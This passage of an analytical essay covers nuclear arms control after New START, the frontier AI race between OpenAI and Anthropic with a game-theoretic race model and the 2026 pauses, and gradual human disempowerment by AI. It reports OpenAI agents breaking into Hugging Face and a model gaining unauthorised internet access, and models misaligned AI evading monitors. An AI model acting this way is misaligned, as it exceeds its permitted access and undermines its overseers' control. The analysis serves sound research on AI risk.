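New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for regular inspections, but inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

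Six months later there was still no treaty. Russia had offered to keep the main limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September the Kremlin said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

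Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, notes that Reagan and Gorbachev made the same vow 41 years earlier. About two years after that vow, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty under which missiles were destroyed.

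China refuses to join the United States and Russia in three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 Russia had 5,459 warheads, the United States 5,177 and China about 600, including retired warheads waiting for dismantling. China had been adding about 100 a year.

Three rivals are harder to satisfy than two. Suppose the United States wants at least as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wants at least as many as the United States. Both can succeed only if China has none. Few strategists insist on exact numbers, and a submarine that an enemy can't find is more useful than an extra hundred warheads in silos. But if governments do judge their safety by comparing totals, each increase gives another government a reason to build more.

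Nuclear testing may also resume. In October 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary then said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin told officials to draw up proposals for possible Russian tests. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret test in 2020, which China denied. The organisation that monitors the test ban said its sensors had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the day of the alleged test.

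The treaties changed what governments did, which counts against the strongest version of the structural claim. But the ABM Treaty, the 1987 missile treaty and New START are no longer in force, while the rivalry they were meant to contain has continued since the Soviet Union collapsed.

### What survival can prove

Two rivals have had nuclear weapons since 1949. The formula used earlier for a century without a catastrophe gives a 93% chance of avoiding nuclear war for the 77 years since then if the yearly risk was 0.1%, and 46% if it was 1%. The chance falls below 5% only if the yearly risk exceeds about 3.8%, so by the usual statistical standard the record can't rule out a yearly risk almost that high. At that risk, another 77 years without nuclear war would be very unlikely.

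The evidence may be weaker still, because people can examine the record only if somebody is left to do so. Let S be the chance of avoiding war, and k the chance that a war would leave people able to study its history. Among the histories in which anyone is studying the question, the share without a war is

S / (S + k(1 − S)).

If a war would always leave such people, k is 1 and the share is S. A peaceful record is then about twice as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one. If k is one half, the shares are 96% and 63%, so a peaceful record is only about one and a half times as likely at the lower risk. If a war would kill everyone, k is zero and the share is 100% at any level of risk, so survivors would always find a peaceful record, however lucky they had been. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the resulting gap in the evidence an "anthropic shadow".

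Not everyone accepts this correction. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen. The prisoner could not have observed being dead, but would still be right to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, human survival could be evidence that the risk was low. But this would only restore the ratio of two to one, which is little reassurance about a risk this serious. Most experts also expect some people would survive a nuclear war, so k is probably well above zero.

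Near-misses are more informative because people live to report them, though it is hard to tell how likely each was to end in war. Governments also keep them secret. Petrov's story became widely known only in the 1990s, and Arkhipov's in 2002, so more recent incidents may not be public yet.

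## The race to build frontier AI

A few companies are competing to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Two of the leaders began as attempts to keep such a race under control. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, and several of its senior researchers left to found Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted to put more weight on safety. If companies race because competition pushes anyone in their position to do so, rather than because reckless people run them, these two should have come to resemble their rivals instead of standing apart.

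### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI's founders hoped to make AI safer by building advanced AI before someone worse did. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people would almost certainly develop it anyway, so it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The nonprofit they announced that December was supposed to be free of any need to make money for investors. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned against a competitive race that left no time for safety precautions. If another careful project came close to building AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, it promised to stop competing with that project and help it.

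Training larger models soon cost more than donors would give. In 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investors' money, capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their stake, and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. The nonprofit's board still controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive. In November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. They had not given safety as their reason, but their legal control gave them little power once the staff and the main investor opposed them.

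In 2023 OpenAI also promised a fifth of its computing power to a team studying how to control AI much smarter than people. The team broke up within a year. One of its leaders, Jan Leike, complained that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety, and moved to Anthropic. In October 2025 OpenAI finished turning its business into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit, and removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint the directors but received only about a quarter of the shares.

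### Anthropic's promises

Anthropic's founders thought they had to build frontier models to study the dangers and influence other companies. They hoped that competing on safety would push rivals to improve their own safety, which they called a "race to the top". In 2022 they finished a first version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, but held it back, partly because they feared it would speed up the race. They released it in March 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had already sped up the race. That September Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind.

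Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* quotes the new version, under which Anthropic will delay dangerous AI "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Whether Anthropic delays a model therefore depends on how close its rivals are as well as how dangerous the model is.

Dubach's *Two Anthropics* reports that Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round, in May 2021, and was valued at $380 billion in February 2026. On 19 November 2026 the company sold about $81 billion of shares to the public, and by the end of that day investors valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026).

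*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, October 2026) describes how the founders keep control of the company. A trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. On almost everything else, the seven founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their own company, as long as at least three of them remain in that company. Shareholders who want faster growth therefore can't vote out cautious managers. But they can sell their shares, and Anthropic still needs customers, researchers and computing power. OpenAI's board had the votes to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, but he returned within days after most employees threatened to leave.

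### What the comparison can show

The two companies have become much more alike. Both gave up or weakened promises that would have made them stop while others continued, and both now raise money on a scale that only commercial success can justify. Google DeepMind has a similar history. Its founders sold the company to Google in 2014 on the understanding that its work would have no military use, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test is whether other people in the same position would have done the same, and by that test these similar outcomes favour a structural explanation.

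It is an imperfect experiment, though, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and shared many of its beliefs, above all that somebody would build this technology soon and that careful people should therefore build it first. Two groups with the same belief might behave alike even if nothing in their situation forced them to. There is also a selection effect, because a company that refuses to race falls behind and people stop counting it as a frontier company, so the frontier companies are bound to look like racers.

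Beth Barnes also left OpenAI, but she founded METR, a nonprofit that tests other organisations' models for dangerous abilities. People can work on AI without joining the race. The pressure to race falls on those who want to stay at the frontier, and Anthropic's founders decided that they had to stay there.

### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out a simple model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and only the first to finish matters. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, which represents its talent, ideas and computing power. Each team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

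Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead of the next one by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by going below s − Δ. Winning like that is worth slightly less than s − Δ, whereas letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up will therefore try to overtake if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which happens when s is above Δ/e. So the leader chooses

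s = Δ/e,

or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. The chance of disaster is then 1 − s:

| | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Lead of 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |

A bigger lead leaves more room for precautions, and Anthropic's revised pledge is based on that assumption. Adding teams leaves less room, because the average gap between the top two falls from a third of μ with two teams to a sixth of μ with five.

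Armstrong and his colleagues also found that information can increase the danger. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each of n teams chooses s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and μ = e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the average chance rises to 67%, because a team that knows the race is close cuts its precautions to almost nothing.

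This result concerns information about who is ahead, so it doesn't justify secrecy about precautions. Two equally capable teams with e = 1 both choose no safety, and disaster is certain. If each could check that the other was keeping a promise of full safety, each would have an even chance of winning and there would be no disaster. The model leaves out such promises because the teams choose their safety levels separately and only once.

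Other assumptions also make the race look more dangerous than a real one would be. AI companies release many models over several years, so they can respond to what rivals did last time. Customers and staff may prefer a careful company. Many accidents do more harm to the company responsible than to its competitors, which gives it a selfish reason to prevent them.

Enmity in the model is how bad it would be for a rival to win, and it depends partly on individuals' judgement, while the leads and the number of teams are set by the situation. In the table, halving enmity helps as much as doubling the lead.

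### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Later that month, staff at competing AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help create ways of slowing AI development. It had more than 1,200 signatures, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter's key claim, according to The Decoder, is that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down on its own.

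OpenAI did slow down on its own for a while. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for good results. The pause covered its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI admitted "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power needed for the work being monitored, which a rival could avoid by skipping the monitoring. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

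In early September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes (quoted in Willison, 2026). On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In a post that reached more than 100 million people overnight, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026). Three days later Siddiqui (2026) reported that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies.

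Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay the next day. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly. Two things had changed his mind: AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps:

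1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination in the second would be legally difficult without government support. One reason is competition law, which is meant to stop rival companies from agreeing to hold back their products. This usually benefits customers but gets in the way when the product is dangerous.

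OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping all training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI describes this pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause, the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier training run of this kind.

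On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

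Soon afterwards, Anthropic and OpenAI made arrangements with outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can remove some confidential details. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI can ask them to delay publication.

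On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, The Next Web, November 2026). The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. Its organisers also cite the commitment to pause that Anthropic dropped in February. The signers include safety researchers, people who want AI to develop faster, and Steven Pinker.

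In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company would also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to help build better ones.

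On 3 December the companies that had signed the Accord agreed on deadlines. Each is to set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

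### How much the pauses prove

A company can stop for a few weeks and survive. OpenAI did it twice in two months and remained one of the leaders. But both pauses followed failures of its own security, when carrying on would have been dangerous for OpenAI itself. They don't show that companies will stop when the danger is to other people.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, it gave up almost half its lead. That is a real sacrifice, but the model also predicts that a leader will give up some of its lead for safety. A company that stopped when level with its rivals, or kept going slowly after they overtook it, would be much stronger evidence against the structural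 explanation, but none has done so yet.

The spread of evaluators might support Amodei's claim that companies can also race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when researchers join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to get a job at Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own embedded evaluators about a month after Anthropic did. It may have been copying Anthropic, but it had also signed the Accord, which calls for outside evaluators, and had a serious accident to answer for. It is hard to tell which of these mattered most.

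Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic's success speeds up both races. Leading gives a company more influence over its rivals' safety practices, but it also gives those rivals more to catch up with. Amodei admits this tension but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that its idea of the top is still far too low.

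### Blaming the race or blaming the racers

Almost everyone involved mixes structural and actor-centred explanations, and most of them have something to gain from the mixture they choose.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's public statements mainly emphasised structural problems. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote on OpenAI's behalf that no company, industry or government could meet the challenge alone. By December Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman were proposing shared thresholds, because a company that holds back by itself can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). This may well be true, but it also makes OpenAI's accident look like everyone's responsibility. On the day of the Accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from their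 own staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, somebody at OpenAI had a choice, and pressure can explain the decision but doesn't excuse it, as with the Uber engineers who switched off the emergency brake.

Amodei's position depends on both explanations. In September he blamed commercial incentives for a possible race to the bottom, which is a reason for laws that also bind his competitors. In his November essay he wrote that AI's danger depends largely on its builders and the societies that govern it. Anthropic's existence makes sense only if that is right, since a company that behaved like its rivals would only add another competitor to the race. The two claims are compatible if incentives leave leaders some freedom. But critics expect him to benefit from either one. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) anticipated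 accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to protect its dominance, or was using frightening predictions as marketing.

The White House has reason to emphasise the character of companies, because if responsible people are enough, the government doesn't have to pass a law that might slow American companies down. Trump praised the signatories for "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, who advises him on AI, had earlier mocked Amodei's call for regulation as a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). After the Accord, Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

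The Center for AI Safety's statement blames only Anthropic, but much of what it says is also true of OpenAI, which has called for slowing down while reporting how much AI speeds up its own research. The signers could answer that Anthropic asks people to trust it more than other companies, so it is fair to hold it to its promises. They have different reasons for wanting people to doubt those promises. Safety researchers may hope to push Anthropic into keeping them, whereas people who want faster development may be glad to weaken the industry's best-known advocate of regulation.

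Coxon had less to gain than most. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he explained that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried about the effect of competition itself: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing on. In the model, this would be a high value of e. The pressure Coxon felt came partly from his colleagues' beliefs about their rivals, which might be wrong.

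### China and the story of a race

An agreement between American companies would still leave them competing with China. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced by Chiang, says that "the AI race is America's to win". At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to Common Dreams.

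AI companies make a similar argument. After a summit in Paris in 2025, Anthropic said governments should discuss the need for democracies to keep the lead. Amodei told ChinaTalk around the same time that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had now joined them. According to Semafor's summary, he wrote in January 2026 that democracies had to outpace autocracies while moving carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He still opposes a complete halt, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

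Some researchers think the race with China is partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of a race could be harmful even if nobody was racing, because it makes people cut corners and see cooperation as weakness. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was trying to build superhuman AI before the United States did. China's "AI Plus" plan of the same year is mostly about using AI in factories, hospitals and public services. Fear alone can create a security dilemma, as it did with the imagined Soviet lead in missiles, and a government that announces it will dominate a technology gives others a reason to be afraid.

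The story is also useful to the companies that tell it. A company that claims to be defending democracy can ask the government for power stations and protection from regulation, and can tell investors that enormous spending is unavoidable. Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning protects a company from lawsuits, but it also signals to investors how powerful the product might be.

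Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, questioned in 2023 whether "arms race" was the right comparison. She imagined a crowd at the edge of thin ice with treasure on the far side. Anyone who sprints may drown everyone, including themselves, so people who understand the danger have a selfish reason to walk. They would sprint only if they thought the ice was thicker than it is, or hated the thought of someone else reaching the treasure first. American and Chinese leaders disagree about how dangerous it is to race to build frontier AI, and so do the companies.

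But the rivalry is only partly a misunderstanding. China has companies near the frontier, and AI is useful in war and espionage, so either government could reasonably worry about falling behind. The model also shows why Amodei wants both agreements with China and limits on the advanced chips it can buy. A longer American lead would leave more time for safety. But the limits could convince Chinese leaders that the United States wants to keep their country down, which would raise enmity and offset some of the benefit. We can't tell from the model which effect is larger.

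The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Brookings found a widening divide between the two countries at that summer's AI summits, and the United States sent only working-level officials to one of them. A hotline won't slow anyone down, and the one Washington and Moscow agreed on in June 1963 didn't either. But less than two months later, they signed the ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

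## Economies and states that no longer need people

Even if companies agreed to build AI slowly, people might still lose influence over the institutions that use it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without any AI seizing power. AI would gradually replace people in the economy, the state and culture, until people could no longer steer any of them or regain the influence they had lost.

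This scenario starts from a kinder view of history than Schmachtenberger's. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions have on the whole served people tolerably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because no economy or state could run without their work. If so, the progress that Pinker and Rosling describe is real, but it depends on economies and states needing people's work, and AI could remove that need.

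### Why being needed helps

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, said "life can only get so bad when you're needed" in an interview published in January 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. He thinks Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best way to make a country grow.

But states have often treated people harshly even while depending on them, as ancient states did with the peasants and slaves they needed to survive. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) gives a result about bargaining that helps to explain why. If a buyer can get the same thing from any of several identical groups, competition drives each group down to what it would have had without a deal. Peasants were in a similar position because a landowner needed peasants but could do without any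 particular one. After the Black Death killed many workers, English landowners had to compete for the rest, and wages rose despite the laws Parliament passed to hold them down.

Some people do well without being needed. Retired people in rich countries do little paid work, but their governments spend more on pensions than on almost anything else. Pensioners vote, and most workers have parents and expect to grow old. It is much less clear that this protection would last if nearly everyone depended on it and few workers were left to pay for it.

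### How the loss could spread

Employers replace workers when AI does their jobs better or more cheaply. Most people live mainly on wages, and their spending largely determines what companies make. If wages shrank as a result, more of the economy would serve other buyers, such as companies that want data centres and machines. People could then be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and people couldn't afford what they need.

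Economists often reply that some work will always be worth paying a person to do, even if AI is better at everything, because the supply of AI is limited. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but expects the trouble of employing people to outweigh the value of their work, just as few employers would want a 12-year-old even at a dollar an hour. This could happen without anyone disliking people. Once machines perform surgery more safely than surgeons, he says, a hospital that lets a person operate will look irresponsible.

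The state would change next, because a government that gets its money from AI companies loses little when its citizens strike, emigrate or refuse to pay taxes. Automated police and armies would remove another check, because human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd or change sides, as the Romanian army did in 1989. Duvenaud adds that citizens without jobs might seem like a nuisance to the government. If a state payment were their only income, they could get ahead only by campaigning for a bigger one, and governments that could ignore such campaigns would be more stable.

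The argument about culture is less familiar. Customs and beliefs have always needed people to pass them on, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected violence and sex. But AI systems can pass ideas to each other, so an idea could spread widely even if it harmed every person who adopted it. People may also prefer AI that is bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of this, but users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly.

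Each of these changes could speed up the others. Companies that profit from automation can lobby for laws that favour it, and a government that depends on taxes from those companies has reason to pass them. People who spend their days talking to AI may come to see a preference for human workers as a prejudice, which would make it easier to replace the workers who remain. Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, asks in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) why the same links would not work in people's favour. Voters who still had power could tax AI companies and regulate addictive products, which would help them keep that power. Because the links can amplify a change in either direction, the argument depends on the initial change, the replacement of workers, being stronger than anything that counteracts it.

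Kulveit and colleagues argue in detail that institutions depend on people's participation and that people would have reasons to hand work over to AI. They mostly assume that AI will become able to do nearly all human work for less money. Their argument also requires competition to be stronger than people's wish to stay in charge, which is harder to establish. Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, says that AI will also help people see what is happening and coordinate, and that it is not clear which force will be stronger.

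### How much dependence is enough

Mohseni has worked out how dependent AI must be on people for an exchange to benefit both. In his model, people receive a share x of all resources, and an AI with goals of its own keeps the rest. With people's help, the AI produces κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability. Without their help it could take everything, but it would produce only θκ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and measures how independent of people it is. An AI that cares nothing for people will therefore accept a deal only if

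κ(1 − x) > θκ, which means x < 1 − θ.

In the model, capability cancels out, so a more capable AI offers people no less as long as it needs them just as much. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive for people, so that they can live as well as they did before AI on a fifth of the resources. If that fifth is also enough to keep them working, a deal can benefit both sides only while θ is below 0.8. When θ reaches 0.9, the AI would give up at most a tenth of the resources, which is too little to leave people as well off as before.

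People may lose out even earlier, because an AI with strong bargaining power only has to offer them enough to keep them working. But people have a second kind of leverage if they can do damage when talks fail, for example by shutting down data centres. If that damage would reduce the AI's output by a fraction γ of its maximum, the most the AI would give up rises to 1 − θ + γ. An AI that no longer needed people at all would leave them as well off as before only if γ were above 0.2.

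Mohseni also considers a population of AI systems in which those that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose the well-behaved systems leave a fifth of their resources to people, the badly behaved ones leave nothing, and monitors confiscate everything from any bad system they catch. Bad behaviour still spreads if the monitors catch fewer than a fifth of the bad systems. If the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, they get worse at their job as bad behaviour spreads. If they catch 40% of bad systems at first, good behaviour collapses once half the population has gone bad. This is the same problem as paying for the fine in the fishing example, except that here the enforcers themselves gradually start to behave badly.

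The model also applies if AI stays a tool. Mohseni points out that the other side of the bargain is then whoever controls the AI, which could be a company or a government. He assumes that AI's independence will grow with its capability and that the damage people can do will shrink in comparison, but the model doesn't prove either. New kinds of work might keep θ well below 1. American horses and mules are a grim precedent, as most disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work, but people, unlike horses, can vote and own shares in AI companies.

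### States that live on oil

In oil-rich states, the nearest existing case, a small workforce can produce most of the government's income, so the government has less need to tax everyone else. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect automation to have a similar effect, which they call the "intelligence curse".

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He tested three explanations:

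- governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people demand less of a say;
- they can spend more on police and soldiers;
- growth based on oil may not bring the social changes, such as better education, that usually lead to democracy.

Ross found at least limited support for all three. Each could also apply to a government that depends on revenue from AI, which could use AI to do the policing as well.

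Comparing countries can make oil look harmful to democracy if the oil producers were already undemocratic when they found it. Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) therefore followed individual countries over long periods. It found that countries did not become less democratic as they came to depend more on oil and minerals, and many of its results suggested a benefit. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, by O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, also found no reliable long-run effect on three standard measures of democracy and civil liberties.

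Ross and a colleague then reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit from developing countries' oil until governments took over the industry during that decade. The timing fits the theory, since oil money can free rulers from depending on their citizens only if the rulers receive it.

Another problem is that the data cover only countries that still exist. PoliSciData's *Correcting the Resource Curse* describes research on the Arabian Peninsula suggesting that this could create a false link between oil and autocracy. If small monarchies with oil stayed independent while larger neighbours absorbed those without it, nearly all the surviving monarchies would have oil, whether or not it had helped their rulers resist democracy.

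*The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a later review by Ross (2013), concluded that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. This is a narrower claim than saying that oil turns democracies into dictatorships, and there are clear exceptions. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it. However, Venezuela, one of its examples of an oil-rich democracy, has since become authoritarian.

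Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969. It puts its oil revenue into a public fund, now worth about $2 trillion, and as a rule the government spends only the expected return, about 3% a year. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a large windfall if they are in place before it arrives, which is encouraging for existing democracies. But Norway still taxes its workers heavily and depends on them to run everything outside the oil industry, so its experience doesn't show what happens when a state stops needing people.

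The Gulf monarchies come closer, and they fit Duvenaud's rule badly. *Position* (2026), a proposal for taxing the use of AI, wrongly describes most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Gulf rulers give their citizens public jobs, subsidies and free health care, but little political power. Foreigners do most private-sector work and have far fewer rights, although the economy would stop without them. Gulf governments look after the people whose loyalty they want rather than the people whose work they need. A government with automated police and soldiers might care less about loyalty too, but no oil state has had them yet.

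### Signs that employers need fewer people

If AI began to make people unnecessary, the effect should appear first in employment. Optimists expect AI to take over parts of most jobs rather than whole jobs, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. They point out that the industrial revolutions destroyed some jobs but created new jobs and industries.

A fall in hiring in some occupations would therefore be hard to interpret, because it would fit the early stages of the scenario but could also be caused by an ordinary new technology. The share of national income that goes to wages would be a better measure of whether people are losing economic power, and the share of tax that comes from wages would show how far governments still depend on people for revenue.

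### Owning capital and voting

Davidson argues that if nobody earned wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are people and could have AI invest it for them. He expects wealth to become extremely concentrated, because few people own much capital, but he doesn't see why those owners would lose control. Only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments, and he thinks they could coordinate if they were about to lose everything. He guesses that everyone losing power even though AI does what people want is about ten times less likely than either a small group taking power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

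Duvenaud replies with historical examples. He told Rob Wiblin that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the best political connections but largely missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings once owned everything and became figureheads. A reader of Davidson's essay objects that kings did not lose power quietly, because Parliament's side executed Charles I and later overthrew James II. The aristocrats are a better example, but many stayed rich for generations, so they are evidence of relative rather than absolute disempowerment.

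Owners may also lose money if they exercise their control over AI. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes a hypothetical company whose share price collapses because its board overruled an AI that had the better strategy.

Kulveit replies to Davidson that property is safe only while a state protects it. One commenter adds that someone who can still work won't starve if they lose their savings, but a pensioner who loses their pension might. If everyone lived off shares instead of jobs, they would therefore depend on their governments even more than people do now.

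*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes that AI agents should operate through a new kind of company, relies on people keeping the power to vote and regulate AI. Kulveit doubts that this formal power will keep giving them real control. He points out that Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no say in what it collects. Davidson asks why officials would let a government's AI serve the institution instead of them. Kulveit thinks this is already normal, because the people nominally in charge of a large organisation often serve it more than they control it.

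Davidson and Kulveit disagree about whether a small elite would keep its power, but both think most people could lose theirs, which is the more important point for anyone outside the elite.

### AI that works for each person

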